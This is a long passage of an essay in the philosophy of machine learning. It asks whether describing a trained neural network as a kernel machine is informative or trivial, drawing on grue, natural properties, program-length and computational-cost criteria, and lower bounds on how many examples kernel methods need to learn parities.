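Further training gives a clearer test. For the earlier network f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both parameters equal to 1, the tangent kernel is the ordinary inner product x · x', and the made-to-order kernel is (x₁ + x₂)(x₁' + x₂'). Each gives an exact kernel machine for the present function. Suppose the network is trained for one more step on the input (1, 0), with a desired output of 2, squared error and a learning rate of 0.1. The slope of the loss with respect to the output is −2, so each kernel predicts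 that the output on any query will rise by 0.2 times the query's similarity to (1, 0). For the query (0, 1), that similarity is 0 under the tangent kernel, which predicts no change, and 1 under the made-to-order kernel, which predicts a rise of 0.2. The training step raises w₁ to 1.2 and leaves w₂ unchanged, so the output on (0, 1) stays at 1, as the tangent kernel predicts.

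## The reply that some kernels are natural and others are contrived

One more training step was enough to separate the tangent kernel from the made-to-order kernel f(x)f(x'). A defender of the kernel description can say that we should have rejected the made-to-order kernel without any test, because it is defined using f, the function it is supposed to describe. We can write down the Gaussian kernel, however, before the network exists. If a machine that used that kernel and stored only the training examples later matched the network, we would have learned something, because most functions do not have that form.

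According to this reply, every function equals some kernel machine, but not always one with a natural kernel. Godfrey-Smith's restriction on grouping physical states is similar, and both depend on what "natural" means.

### Grue and natural properties

The philosopher Nelson Goodman introduced the standard example of a contrived classification in 1954. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* defines a thing as *grue* if it is green and someone observed it before a certain time t, or if it is blue and nobody observed it before t. Before t, every emerald examined is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second implies that the first emerald dug up after t will be blue.

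"Grue" looks suspicious because its definition mentions a time, but whether a definition mentions a time depends on which words you start with. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue if observed before t and green otherwise) would have to define "green" as "grue if observed before t and bleen otherwise". Goodman's own solution relied on a fact about our habits rather than about emeralds, which is that "green" has a long record of successful use in predictions and "grue" has none.

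Kernels have the same problem. Given any kernel K and a set of training inputs, we can define a second kernel that equals K(x, x') when both inputs are in the training set or neither is, and −K(x, x') when exactly one is. This is a valid kernel because it only reverses the vector φ(x) for every input outside the training set. The two kernels agree on the training data, so a learning algorithm finds the same weights, fit and kernel norm with either one. The training data therefore give us no reason to prefer one kernel over the other, even though, with b at zero, their predictions on every new input have opposite signs.

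In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, the philosopher David Lewis (1983) argues that some properties are more natural than others, independently of us. He counts any class of things as a property, however miscellaneous. Any two things, whether perfect duplicates or nothing alike, then share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others, so counting shared properties cannot measure resemblance. Lewis therefore singles out a small minority of properties as *natural*, to varying degrees. These properties make the things that share them resemble each other, and they affect what things can cause. Lewis says that grueness does not make grue things resemble one another.

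In the XOR example, treating all properties equally means averaging the made-to-order kernels for all 16 labellings of the four inputs. Each of these kernels scores 1 for two inputs with the same label and −1 for two with different labels. An input always has the same label as itself, so its average similarity to itself is 1. Any two different inputs share a label under eight labellings and differ under the other eight, so their average similarity is 0. The average is therefore the exact-match kernel, which turned the kernel machine into a lookup table. A kernel that scores some pairs of different inputs as more similar than others has to favour some properties, and the defender has to say which properties deserve it.

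### Three tests

"Natural" could mean at least three things here, and they do not always go together.

A kernel passes the *timing test* if someone fixed it before seeing the labels. Kernels can fail to different degrees. An engineer who tries ten widths for a Gaussian kernel and keeps the best has used the labels, but a choice among ten options can carry at most about 3.3 bits of information about them. With 1,000 examples labelled 1 or −1, choosing a made-to-order kernel carries 999 bits, which is everything about the labels except their overall sign. The same formula can pass or fail depending on its history. The kernel x₁x₂x₁'x₂' fails if someone writes it down after working out XOR, but passes if they write it down beforehand. The timing test does not rule out every contrived kernel. The grue-like kernel passes because it depends on which inputs are in the training set and not on their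 labels.

The *length test* is whether the kernel has a short description. Millhouse (2019), in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, proposes a test of this kind for deciding what a physical system computes. An interpretation consists of one function that maps the system's states to the states of an abstract machine, and another that maps inputs to the machine to interventions on the system. Any counterfactual that is true of the machine must correspond to one that is true of the system. Millhouse then compares rival interpretations by their *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Putnam's interpretation of a rock would do badly because its mapping has to list the rock's conditions one by one.

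A Gaussian kernel takes one line of code, whereas the contrived kernel K(x, x') = f(x)f(x') is about as complex as f, the function it is meant to explain. A program for K needs only a program for f and an instruction to multiply. It cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for f, because dividing K(x, x_0) by the square root of K(x_0, x_0) gives f(x) up to sign, for any x_0 where f(x_0) is not zero.

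A kernel passes the *recognition test* if people would recognise it as a measure of similarity. Balcan and colleagues complain that the standard theory of kernels does not require this. Under that theory, a kernel is good for a problem if a flat boundary in feature space separates the two classes with a wide margin on each side. A kernel can meet this condition even when, by its own measure, many examples are more similar to the wrong class than to their own.

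Their example uses the ordinary inner product and three groups of points on the unit circle. Half of the positive examples are 30° above the horizontal on the right, and the other half are at the same height on the left. The negative examples are 30° below the horizontal on the right. A horizontal line separates the classes with a margin of 1/2. But a positive example on the right has a similarity of 1/2 to every negative example and an average similarity of only 1/4 to the positive ones. Half of the positive examples are identical to it, with a similarity of 1, and the other half have a similarity of −1/2.

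Balcan and colleagues first propose a more intuitive standard, that nearly every example should be more similar, on average, to random examples of its own class than to random examples of the other class, by at least some gap γ. A simple rule can then classify a new input by comparing its average similarity to a sample from each class, even if the similarity function isn't a kernel. This standard excludes some useful kernels, including the inner product in the example above, so they broaden it by giving some examples less weight than others.

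But the made-to-order kernel meets even the stricter standard perfectly. If f gives the correct labels, two examples have similarity 1 when they are in the same class and −1 when they are not. The gap is 2, the largest possible for similarities between −1 and 1. Balcan and colleagues are looking for functions that help with learning, so this isn't a defect in their theory, but it means we can't distinguish natural kernels from contrived ones by their usefulness for a task.

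### Four kernels

The tangent kernel at initialisation is an important case for the defender. Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler showed in 2018 that, as a network's layers widen, its tangent kernel before training approaches one given by a fixed formula, and training barely changes the kernel. The formula depends on the architecture and on how the engineer draws the random starting parameters. For a plain network in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer, the kernel's value for two inputs depends only on their lengths and the angle between them.

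| Kernel | Fixed before the labels? | Short description? | Recognisable similarity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | yes, apart from tuning the width | yes | yes, closeness |
| Tangent kernel at initialisation | yes | yes, for very wide networks | often, for plain networks |
| Path kernel | no | only as a recipe that includes the training data | not reliably |
| f(x)f(x'), with f a trained network | no | about as long as f | yes, "gets the same answer" |

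The first two kernels do well, though the Gaussian can still be a poor measure of closeness, as Corfield's shifted "1" showed. The kernels in the last two rows, the path kernel and f(x)f(x'), both fail the timing test. This is a problem because Domingos's theorem about trained networks uses the path kernel.

The length test does not separate the two kernels either, because their programs are about the same length. A program for the path kernel must specify the architecture, starting parameters, training data and training procedure, and then accumulate the gradients. A program for the made-to-order kernel can use the same specification to train the network and then multiply two of its outputs. The made-to-order kernel may even do better on the recognition test. It is easy to understand what it means for a classifier to put two inputs in the same class, while Bell and colleagues found a kernel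 whose values did not track ordinary distance.

Computing f(x)f(x') requires only the outputs of f, so two networks with identical outputs share this kernel. They can still have different path kernels, because the path kernel depends on how a network's parameters affected its outputs during training. This difference is a good reason to take the path kernel more seriously, but it has little to do with naturalness in any of the three senses.

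### Kernel-target alignment

Machine-learning researchers have a standard way to measure how well a kernel suits a set of labels. *Kernel-target alignment*, which Nello Cristianini and colleagues introduced in 2001, compares the kernel's similarities with the products of the labels:

A = Σ y_i y_j K(x_i, x_j) / (√(Σ K(x_i, x_j)²) · Σ y_i²)

The sums run over all pairs of training examples, and y_i is the label of x_i. If we treat the table of similarities and the table of label products as two long vectors, A is the cosine of the angle between them. It reaches 1 when the kernel is proportional to y_i y_j on every pair.

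On the four XOR inputs, alignment is 0 for the ordinary inner product x · x', 0.5 for the exact-match kernel, about 0.71 for the squared inner product (x · x')², and 1 for the made-to-order kernel x₁x₂x₁'x₂'. The ideal kernel is the product of the two inputs' labels, so it is the trivial kernel f(x)f(x') with f(x) as the correct label. Anyone who could compute it for new inputs would already know their labels and would not need a kernel machine.

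Perfect alignment on the training data also doesn't guarantee anything about new data. Suppose a kernel equals the product of the two inputs' labels when both are training examples, and 0 otherwise. This kernel is valid and its alignment on the training set is 1, but if b is zero, its kernel machine outputs 0 for every new input. Alignment on a sample is a fair guide to other data if the kernel was chosen without looking at that sample's labels. Otherwise, one has to measure alignment on examples that were not used to choose the kernel.

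Alignment is still useful for watching a network learn. Guo and colleagues measured a version of alignment that first subtracts the average similarities, and found that the alignment between the tangent kernel and the label kernel tracked the progress of training in several architectures. This is awkward for the defender, because as a network learns its task, its kernel moves away from one that an engineer could have written down in advance and towards the label kernel, which is the triviality objection's best example.

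### How far the tangent kernel moves

In a very wide network the tangent kernel hardly moves, because many units share the work and each needs to change only a little. A small network without a nonlinearity shows this exactly. Let

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ u_j (v_j · x)

where x has two entries and there are m units. Each unit j has a pair of incoming weights v_j and one outgoing weight u_j. Start every u_j at 1, and divide the units equally among the four starting values v_j = (±1, ±1). The initial output is zero for every input, and the tangent kernel is 2(x · x') whatever the width. Then train by gradient flow with squared error on two examples, (1, 0) with desired output 3 and (0, 1) with desired output 0. The network learns the function 3x₁, and its tangent kernel becomes

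2c x₁x₁' + (1 + c) x₂x₂', where c = √(1 + 9/m)

| Units | Coefficient of x₁x₁' | Coefficient of x₂x₂' | Alignment with the desired outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| any number, before training | 2 | 2 | 0.707 |
| 4 | 3.61 | 2.80 | 0.790 |
| 100 | 2.09 | 2.04 | 0.715 |
| 10,000 | 2.001 | 2.000 | 0.707 |

After training, all these networks compute the same function. The kernel that someone could have written down before training still describes the 10,000-unit network almost perfectly, but in the four-unit network, training has changed the kernel to give the first input more weight than the second.

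Practical networks resemble the narrow case more than the wide one. Guo and colleagues say that the equivalence with a fixed kernel breaks down for networks of finite width, and that the best networks consistently beat the kernels derived from their random starting points by substantial margins. If the fixed kernel fully described these networks, training them would bring no such gain. In their visualizations of MNIST and CIFAR-10, the tangent kernel sorted the images by class only after training. They add that researchers still poorly understand how much the kernel changes and how the data shape it.

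The defender therefore faces a trade-off. The initial tangent kernel passes the timing test but describes real networks badly, while the kernel that gives an exact description depends on the labels.

### Learning a kernel by an explicit rule

A kernel can depend on the labels without being a copy of the answers. *Recursive feature machines*, which Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described in the journal Science in 2024, learn a kernel by a rule that fits in a few lines. They start from a kernel based on distance, such as

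K_M(x, x') = exp(−d/L), where d² = (x − x')ᵀ M (x − x')

Here L sets the width, and the matrix M determines how much a difference in each direction counts. At first M is the identity matrix, so d is ordinary distance. The algorithm fits a kernel machine to the training data and computes the gradient g_i of the fitted function with respect to the input at each training example. It then replaces M with the average of the products g_i g_iᵀ, which gives more weight to differences in directions that strongly affect the output, and repeats the process.

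If the fitted function is close to 3x₁, its gradient is close to (3, 0) everywhere. The new M has an entry of about 9 for the first input and entries near 0 elsewhere, so the kernel treats two points that differ only in x₂ as nearly identical. If the fitted function is XOR, x₁x₂, the gradient is (x₂, x₁). Averaging over the four inputs gives the identity matrix again, so M does not change. The resulting kernel reflects that both inputs matter equally, but not how they combine. It can still represent all 16 labellings of the four inputs, while the made-to-order kernel can represent only two.

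For two inputs, M has only three separate numbers, too few to encode much of an answer. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image it has 307,720, so its size is less of a safeguard. But M can only stretch or shrink distances along straight directions in the input space, so it cannot pull together an arbitrary collection of images just because they share a label.

We can obtain this kernel without training a neural network, so it doesn't rely on anything a network has learned. A close match between such a kernel machine and a particular network would support Belkin's hope of using kernels to isolate the part of a network that matters. Radhakrishnan and colleagues argue that the connection is real, because they found that the weight matrices in a trained network's layers emphasise much the same directions as the averaged gradients.

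The path kernel has no such independence, since it is computed from the network's own gradients. One way to test whether it contains more than the answers is to give it a different task. In the small example, the tangent kernel of the four-unit network can learn to output x₂, because its coefficient for x₂ is still 2.80, while the made-to-order kernel for 3x₁ never can. By this test the learned kernel is clearly not trivial. The evidence from images is less encouraging, because the network that Guo and colleagues trained on the digits 0 to 4 did not group 5 to 9. Its tangent kernel seems to have contained much information about the training labels and less about the shapes of digits in general.

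### Natural for whom?

Goodman doubted that resemblance is independent of who makes the comparison. In a 1972 essay, he gave the example of airport baggage. A passenger cares about a bag's destination and owner, while a pilot cares about its weight, so they will disagree about which bags are alike. Similarly, pixel-by-pixel distance is a sensible measure for someone testing a camera but a poor one for someone reading digits.

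Lewis's followers reply that green would be more natural than grue even if intelligent life had never existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that other philosophers think this mistakes our own concerns for a feature of the world. Shamik Dasgupta raises a similar doubt by inventing "graturalness", which grue has more of than green. To the claim that naturalness matters because natural properties make things similar, he replies that gratural properties make things "grimilar", and asks why similarity should matter more. A defender of the grue-like kernel could answer every defence of the Gaussian in this way. But the encyclopedia notes that the strategy is so general that it is unclear whether any claim about what is valuable for its own sake could be defended against it.

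The defender may not need naturalness in Lewis's sense. Curtis-Trudel takes no position on whether good labelling schemes reflect the deep structure of the world, and holds that a researcher's aims can justify choosing one. If the aim is to predict what a network does with new inputs, the Gaussian and its grue-like counterpart give opposite predictions, and the researcher can run the network to see which is right, a result that doesn't depend on the researcher's aims.

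### Short in which language?

The length test looks more objective than an appeal to resemblance, but program length depends on the programming language. *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part II* summarises the standard reassurance that switching from one universal computer to another changes the complexity of a string by at most the length of a program that makes one computer imitate the other, which is the same limit for every string. But the choice of universal computer is arbitrary, and the limit can be large. One could design a language in which a single symbol stands for a particular trained network. In that language f(x)f(x') would be shorter than the Gaussian kernel, much as "grue" is a simple word for people who grew up with it.

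Bennett (2024) argues in *Is Complexity an Illusion?* that simplicity is a property of a description's form, while generalising well is a property of the function it describes. In interactive settings, Bennett argues, any correlation between the two depends on how one interprets the form. A kernel with a short description is therefore not guaranteed to predict well.

There are also several kinds of simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish the number of entities an explanation mentions, the length of its description given a background theory, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. They warn that these measures can rank explanations differently, as they do with kernels. The made-to-order machine stores one example with one weight, so it is simpler by number of entities. A Gaussian machine may store thousands of examples, but its kernel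 is far shorter to describe.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also discuss the physicist David Deutsch's idea that a good explanation is *hard to vary*, meaning that one cannot easily adjust it to fit contrary evidence. This criterion identifies the problem with f(x)f(x') better than length does. If the network had computed a different function, we would have put it into the same formula and been equally satisfied. A Gaussian machine with fixed stored examples is harder to adjust, and this difference holds whether or not f has a short name.

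### When the contrived description is the true one

A correct description can look contrived, even though naturalness is supposed to be a sign of correctness. When one computer implements another by running a program, features such as virtual memory make the mapping between the two complicated. Critics can use such cases against simplicity criteria, since the complicated mapping is the right one. In *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations* (2018), Millhouse replies that these mappings are less complicated than they seem and may even support the simplicity criterion, but he also raises a new problem for such criteria and offers only a tentative solution.

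Neural networks may be worse in this respect, because nobody designed their internal workings to be readable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider whether networks rely on "alien concepts", which affect their behaviour but which no person could understand. They hope such concepts are rare or unimportant, and present this as a conjecture their field depends on. If they are wrong, a network's real measure of similarity might fail the recognition test completely, so rejecting kernels that look strange could rule out the true one.

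Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation as *faithful* only if it matches a network's internal activity at each layer, not just its outputs. The made-to-order kernel can fail this requirement even if it is short or familiar, and a strange kernel might meet it.

Faithfulness is not enough for a good explanation either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that one can always explain a network's output by writing out every step of the calculation that produced it. This trace is a formal proof that the network gives that output for that input, but it is seldom a good explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating. What counts as illuminating depends partly on the concepts and aims of the person asking. The exact kernel machine that Bell and colleagues constructed partly resembles such a trace. It was not contrived to fit the outputs and follows the training run step by step, but writing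 it out requires the gradients of every training example at every step.

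## The reply that some descriptions are short and cheap and others are not

Writing out the exact kernel machine for a network takes far more work than running the network. A defender might use differences like this to separate informative redescriptions from trivial ones. On this view, a redescription is informative when it needs few stored examples, has a small kernel norm or takes little computation.

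In this simple form, the reply does not exclude the made-to-order kernel f(x)f(x'). That kernel needs one stored example and gives f a norm of 1. Each query takes one run of f and a couple of multiplications, so the machine needs about as much compute as f itself. The defender therefore has to add a requirement, either that the kernel be easier to compute than f or that the same kernel work for many functions.

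### A waterfall that plays chess

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson answers a version of Putnam's and Searle's argument in which a waterfall plays chess. Like Putnam's argument about the rock, this version depends on how we label the physical states. If the laws of physics are reversible, different initial states of the waterfall lead to different final states. We can therefore number some initial states and label their final states so that the waterfall computes any rearrangement of the numbers, including one that represents a chess program.

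Aaronson argues that to choose a chess move with the waterfall's help, we would need efficient ways to turn a chess position into an initial state and to read a good move off the final state. Complexity theorists call such a translation a *reduction*. Aaronson thinks it overwhelmingly likely that any reduction from chess to waterfalls would just solve the chess problem itself. He conjectures that for any chess program that uses a waterfall, there is an equally good program that doesn't use one and needs similar time and memory. If he is right, the waterfall contributes nothing to the chess, regardless of who is watching.

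Aaronson's claim is a conjecture, and it assumes a reasonable way of encoding the waterfall's states as strings of bits. A critic may suspect that by requiring a "reasonable" encoding, Aaronson assumes what he wants to show. Aaronson replies that every computational problem requires a choice of encoding. Factoring whole numbers is trivial if each number is given as a list of its prime factors, but nobody concludes that factoring is easy. If encoding the waterfall's states required solving chess problems, simulating the waterfall would no longer be only a problem about waterfalls.

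Complexity theorists faced the same difficulty in defining the hardest problems in P, the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the length of the input. They count a problem in P among the hardest if every other problem in P reduces to it. If the reduction could itself take polynomial time, every problem in P would qualify, because the reduction could solve the original problem and ignore the other one. Theorists therefore allow only weaker reductions, such as those whose working memory grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Aaronson concludes more generally that a claim that two computations are equivalent is empty unless we can show the equivalence by means too weak to solve either problem.

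The made-to-order kernel violates this rule because computing even one similarity requires computing f, which makes the stored example unnecessary. The Gaussian kernel satisfies it, since comparing two lists of 100 numbers takes about 100 subtractions and multiplications, whatever function the machine computes. If a Gaussian machine with a modest number of stored examples matched a deep network, the examples and their weights would have to account for whatever distinguishes the network's function from others.

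The rule has to cover memory as well as time, because otherwise lookup tables would satisfy it. Šekrst and Skansi (2021), in *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?*, describe a child who multiplies 771 by 81 using a memorised table of single-digit products. A child who had memorised the products of all two- and three-digit numbers would answer at once, but would need a table of about a million entries instead of 100. A kernel machine can also trade memory for time by storing more examples.

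### One kernel for one function, or one kernel for many

Every lock has a key that opens it, but it does not follow that one key opens every lock. Two claims about kernels differ in the same way:

- For every function f, there is a kernel under which f needs only one stored example.
- There is a kernel under which every function in some large class needs only a few stored examples.

The first claim is trivial because the made-to-order kernel proves it. The second claim is strong and often false, because someone has to choose the kernel before knowing which function in the class it must describe.

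Malach, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels*, build this distinction into their definition of learning. They note that a trivial procedure can "learn" any single source of labelled data, because we can write a good predictor into the procedure in advance, for example by using a kernel whose only feature is that predictor. They therefore define a learning problem as a family of possible sources, and a method solves the problem only if it succeeds on all of them.

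A kernel can also depend on some facts about the data without depending on the target function. Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020), in *Approximate is Good Enough*, distinguish a kernel that must work for every distribution of inputs from one chosen after seeing which inputs are common. An engineer could build the second kind from unlabelled examples. Both are chosen before the target function.

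The second claim was that a few stored points would suffice. A universal kernel does not establish this, because it may need more than a few.

### How many examples a fixed kernel needs

Some classes of functions take many examples to learn, whatever the kernel. *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation* (Hsu, 2025) gives a short proof. The proof treats functions as vectors, with the inner product ⟨f, g⟩ equal to the average of f(x)g(x) over the possible inputs. A set of functions is *orthonormal* if each has an average square of 1 and any two have an inner product of 0. Error is the average squared difference between the method's output and the target function, so a method that always outputs 0 has an error of 1 on every function in an orthonormal set.

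Suppose there are N orthonormal targets, and a kernel method with n examples achieves an average error of at most ε on every one of them. Then

n ≥ (1 − ε)N

The method always returns a function of the form Σ a_i K(x, x_i), so its output lies in the space W of all weighted sums of the n functions K(x, x_1), …, K(x, x_n). W has at most n dimensions and does not depend on the labels. The labels only affect which function the method picks from W.

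The closest function in W to a target φ_j is the target's perpendicular projection onto W, or its shadow. By Pythagoras, the remaining error is 1 minus the squared length of the shadow. Let u_1, …, u_m be orthonormal functions that span W, with m no larger than n. The squared length of the shadow of φ_j is the sum of ⟨u_k, φ_j⟩² over k. Adding this up over all the targets and changing the order of the sums gives

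Σ_j Σ_k ⟨u_k, φ_j⟩² = Σ_k Σ_j ⟨u_k, φ_j⟩² ≤ m ≤ n

The inequality holds because, for each k, the sum over j is the squared length of the projection of u_k onto the space spanned by the targets, which is at most 1 because u_k has length 1. The total over all k is therefore at most n, so the average error over the N targets is at least 1 − n/N. If no error exceeds ε, then 1 − n/N ≤ ε, which rearranges to the bound.

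The same thing happens in ordinary space with three perpendicular arrows of length 1 and a flat plane. If the plane is tilted equally towards all three, each arrow's shadow on it has a squared length of 2/3, which leaves an error of 1/3. Turning the plane until it contains one arrow removes that arrow's error but adds the same amount to the combined error of the other two.

The XOR kernels meet the bound exactly. On the four inputs (±1, ±1), the functions 1, x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂ are orthonormal. With two stored examples, the kernel (x · x')² reproduces 1 and x₁x₂ with error 0 but captures nothing of x₁ or x₂, so the error for each of those is 1. The average error is 1/2, which equals 1 − 2/4.

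The bound can be severe for larger versions of XOR. A *k-sparse parity* on d inputs, each 1 or −1, is the product of some k of those inputs. If all combinations of inputs are equally likely, different parities are orthogonal, because multiplying two of them leaves the product of the inputs that occur in only one, and this averages to zero. With d = 100 and k = 3 there are 100 × 99 × 98 / 6 = 161,700 parities. To reach an error of 0.1 on all of them, a kernel method needs at least 0.9 × 161,700 = 145,530 examples. Adding a constant b would not help, since a constant function is orthogonal to all of these parities.

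Requiring a small norm does not avoid this. A kernel built for one parity gives that parity a norm of 1. Averaging such kernels over all 161,700 parities produces a single kernel that can represent any of them and still gives each input a similarity of 1 to itself. But under this kernel each parity has a norm of √161,700, or about 402. The number of examples that guarantees good learning grows with the squared norm, which here is 161,700. Kamath and colleagues prove more generally that if a kernel gives every function in a class a small norm, a limited number of randomly chosen features can approximate the whole class.

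Kamath and colleagues prove a similar result for functions that may seem a less artificial test than parities, namely those that a single unit of a network can compute. The unit is of the common type that replaces negative totals with zero. It has n normally distributed inputs, and its weights and offset grow at most polynomially with n. If a kernel's list of features is fixed in advance, or drawn at random without reference to the target, the list must be exponentially long in n to approximate all these functions with small squared error.

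### Learning a parity without a kernel

The figure of 145,530 examples matters because another method, testing all 161,700 candidates against random examples, needs only about 30. A wrong parity agrees with the correct label on a random example half the time, so the expected number of wrong candidates that fit all 30 labels is 161,699/2³⁰, or about 0.00015. This search is quick for parities of three inputs but soon becomes impractical for larger ones, since there are about 17 trillion parities of ten inputs out of 100.

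If the learner can choose the inputs, a much faster method works for parities of any size. The learner sets every position to 1 except the i-th, which it sets to −1. The label is −1 if the i-th position belongs to the parity and 1 otherwise. Repeating this for each position identifies the parity with 100 labels. If some labels are wrong, the learner can compare many pairs of inputs that differ only in the i-th position and take a majority vote.

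Complexity theorists call such requests *membership queries*. The queries are *non-adaptive* if the learner chooses all of them before seeing any labels. Hsu reports that efficient algorithms using non-adaptive queries can learn any parity from a number of examples polynomial in d and 1/ε, even if random noise corrupts the labels. For k-sparse parities, the number needs to grow only with k, log d and 1/ε. Nobody knows how to learn arbitrary parities efficiently from noisy labels without such queries, and researchers conjecture that it is impossible.

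Kernel methods cannot benefit from the same access. Hsu's proof doesn't depend on where the stored examples come from, so it still applies if the method chooses its inputs in advance. There are 2¹⁰⁰ parities of 100 input variables, and to handle all of them a kernel method would need over 10³⁰ examples, while the direct method needs 100.

The proof assumes that W does not depend on the target. The path kernel depends on the labels because they affect the course of training, so the theorem in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* is consistent with Hsu's bound. The bound rules out the stronger claim that some kernel available before training could match the network with a similar number of examples, at least if networks can learn such classes from few examples.

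### Gradient descent against tangent kernels

Malach and colleagues prove that gradient descent can do this. Their task is again to learn a k-sparse parity, but the inputs contain a hint. With probability α, all the inputs are biased, and each is 1 three-quarters of the time. Otherwise, they are all fair. With k = 3 and α = 0.1, each input in the parity has a correlation of 0.025 with the label, and every other input has a correlation of about 0.006.

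They designed a network with one adjustable parameter per input, all starting at zero. While the parameters are small, the output is roughly a weighted sum of the inputs. Once some parameters reach 3/d, where d is the number of inputs, the output becomes the product of those parameters' inputs. The first gradient step raises each parameter in proportion to its input's correlation with the label. With a suitable learning rate, the parameters for the inputs in the parity reach about 4/d and the others about 1/d. The network then computes the parity correctly on every input.

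The tangent kernel at the starting point is 4(x · x'). Kernel machines that use it can only compute linear functions, so they can pick up the hint but cannot multiply the inputs. Malach and colleagues use half the squared error, which gives a score of 0.5 for always answering 0. On this scale the tangent kernel's error is at least 0.5 − α/2, or 0.45 when α = 0.1. Other kernels fixed in advance do little better. For any kernel with p features, there is some parity on which its error is at least

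0.5 − α/2 − p/(2N)

where N is the number of possible parities. They prove a similar limit for kernels with any number of features if the norm is restricted.

By building the multiplication into the network, they built in only the knowledge that the target is a parity, which a designer of kernels may use too. They also trained an ordinary two-layer network with 128 hidden units on parities of 7 out of 128 inputs. There are about 95 billion such parities and the network has fewer than 17,000 parameters, so p/(2N) is negligible for its tangent kernel. The network learned the parity when the hint was present, while the best predictor based on the tangent kernel could not do much better than 0.5.

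Malach and colleagues add in a footnote that, for each parity, the tangent kernel would do as well as the network if it were taken at the parameters gradient descent reaches. Using that kernel to learn the parity would require already knowing the parity. A kernel obtained from the finished training run has the same problem, so its good fit to the network is not evidence that a kernel method could have replaced the training.

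Whether learning can begin still depends partly on the initial tangent kernel. If a network starts by answering 0 to every input and gradient descent succeeds, the initial tangent kernel must do at least slightly better than always answering 0. Otherwise the first gradient would be too small to detect, and the parameters would not move. Malach and colleagues also show that this guarantee disappears if the network's initial outputs are not zero, and that gradient descent can then succeed on a problem where no kernel of reasonable size gains an appreciable advantage.

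### Why classification is harder to settle

All these bounds concern squared error, but many networks are classifiers, for which only the sign of the output matters. A machine that outputs 0.01 when the right answer is 1 and −0.01 when it is −1 classifies every input correctly, yet its average squared error is about 0.98. So a kernel method could in principle classify parities well with far fewer examples than Hsu's bound requires for squared error.

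Kamath and colleagues prove one bound for classification, using targets that copy one of the d inputs. Kernel methods need a number of examples proportional to d, whereas a direct method needs only about the logarithm of d. This gap is exponential, but d is also the length of a single input, so any learner must do work proportional to d just to read one example. For parities with squared error, by contrast, the resources kernel methods need grow exponentially with the length of an input.

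Proving an equally strong bound for classification would solve a famous, long-standing problem, which is to prove that some explicit function needs depth-two threshold circuits larger than any polynomial in the length of its input. A *threshold gate* compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a cut-off. A depth-two threshold circuit feeds the outputs of several such gates into one more. Josh Alman and Ryan Williams showed that if small depth-two threshold circuits can evaluate every function in a class, then a modest number of random features is enough to classify the class approximately. So a proof that some explicit class needs a vast number of features would also prove that no small depth-two threshold circuit can evaluate it.

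Lower bounds for depth-2 threshold circuits have improved recently, but only at polynomial scales. *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (Chen, Tal and Wang, 2026) gets past the quadratic barrier that had limited lower bounds on the number of gates for a decade. *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM ◦ THR and THR ◦ THR* (Nag, 2026) proves a nearly cubic lower bound on the number of connections. We would expect a strong bound for classification to be hard to prove even if it were true, so the lack of one is weak evidence that kernels that take little computation exist.

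The size of a description also depends on how many errors we accept. Kamath and colleagues describe a class of functions of n variables that random features can classify with an error rate of ε using on the order of n⁴/ε features. Classifying every input correctly for every function in the class takes a number of features exponential in n^(1/4). Someone who insists on an exact redescription may therefore conclude that a kernel needs too many features, even when far fewer would make it nearly right.

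### The cost of the path kernel

The path kernel fares badly if we judge it by computation. Evaluating it directly means taking an inner product between the query's gradient and each training example's gradient at each step of training. With 50,000 examples, 10,000 steps that each use the full dataset, and a million parameters, this takes about

50,000 × 10,000 × 1,000,000 = 5 × 10¹⁴

operations per query. Running the trained network takes about 10⁶. If the network answers in a millisecond, the kernel machine would need almost six days.

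The description also breaks Aaronson's rule, because any computer powerful enough to calculate one similarity could have computed the network's answer directly. Comparing the query with a single example takes 10,000 × 1,000,000 = 10¹⁰ operations, 10,000 times as many as running the network.

We can reduce the computation by changing its order. At each step, we first add up the examples' gradients, each multiplied by its loss slope. This sum is the update that training made to the parameters, so we need only one inner product with the query's gradient per step.

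| Method of answering one query | Operations | What the query's gradient is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Direct evaluation of the path kernel | 5 × 10¹⁴ | every example at every step |
| Adding up the examples first | 10¹⁰ | one combined update per step |
| Running the trained network | 10⁶ | nothing |

All three methods give the same output if the training steps are small. But the calculation in the second row leaves out the individual examples, and the one in the third row also leaves out the training history.

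Domingos regards this saving as an advantage of the theorem. Ordinary kernel methods usually compute the similarity of every pair of training examples, which for 50,000 examples means a table of 2.5 billion entries. They then compare each query with the stored examples one by one. According to Domingos, gradient descent avoids both steps because it superposes the examples in the network's parameters, so neither the storage nor the time needed depends on how many there are. Kernel methods could therefore handle large datasets and use the same specialised hardware as deep networks.

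A critic can answer that the object that needs few operations is then the network, not the kernel machine. Anyone explaining how the kernel machine produces its answer in 10⁶ operations will describe a network multiplying signals by parameters. The network does all the computation, so we can drop the comparisons with examples, just as we could drop the waterfall in the waterfall argument because the translation did all the computation.

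In a linear model, superposition is literal. Multiplying the query by the weights gives the sum of all the separate matches, as in the linear layer that Irie and colleagues rewrote as a memory.

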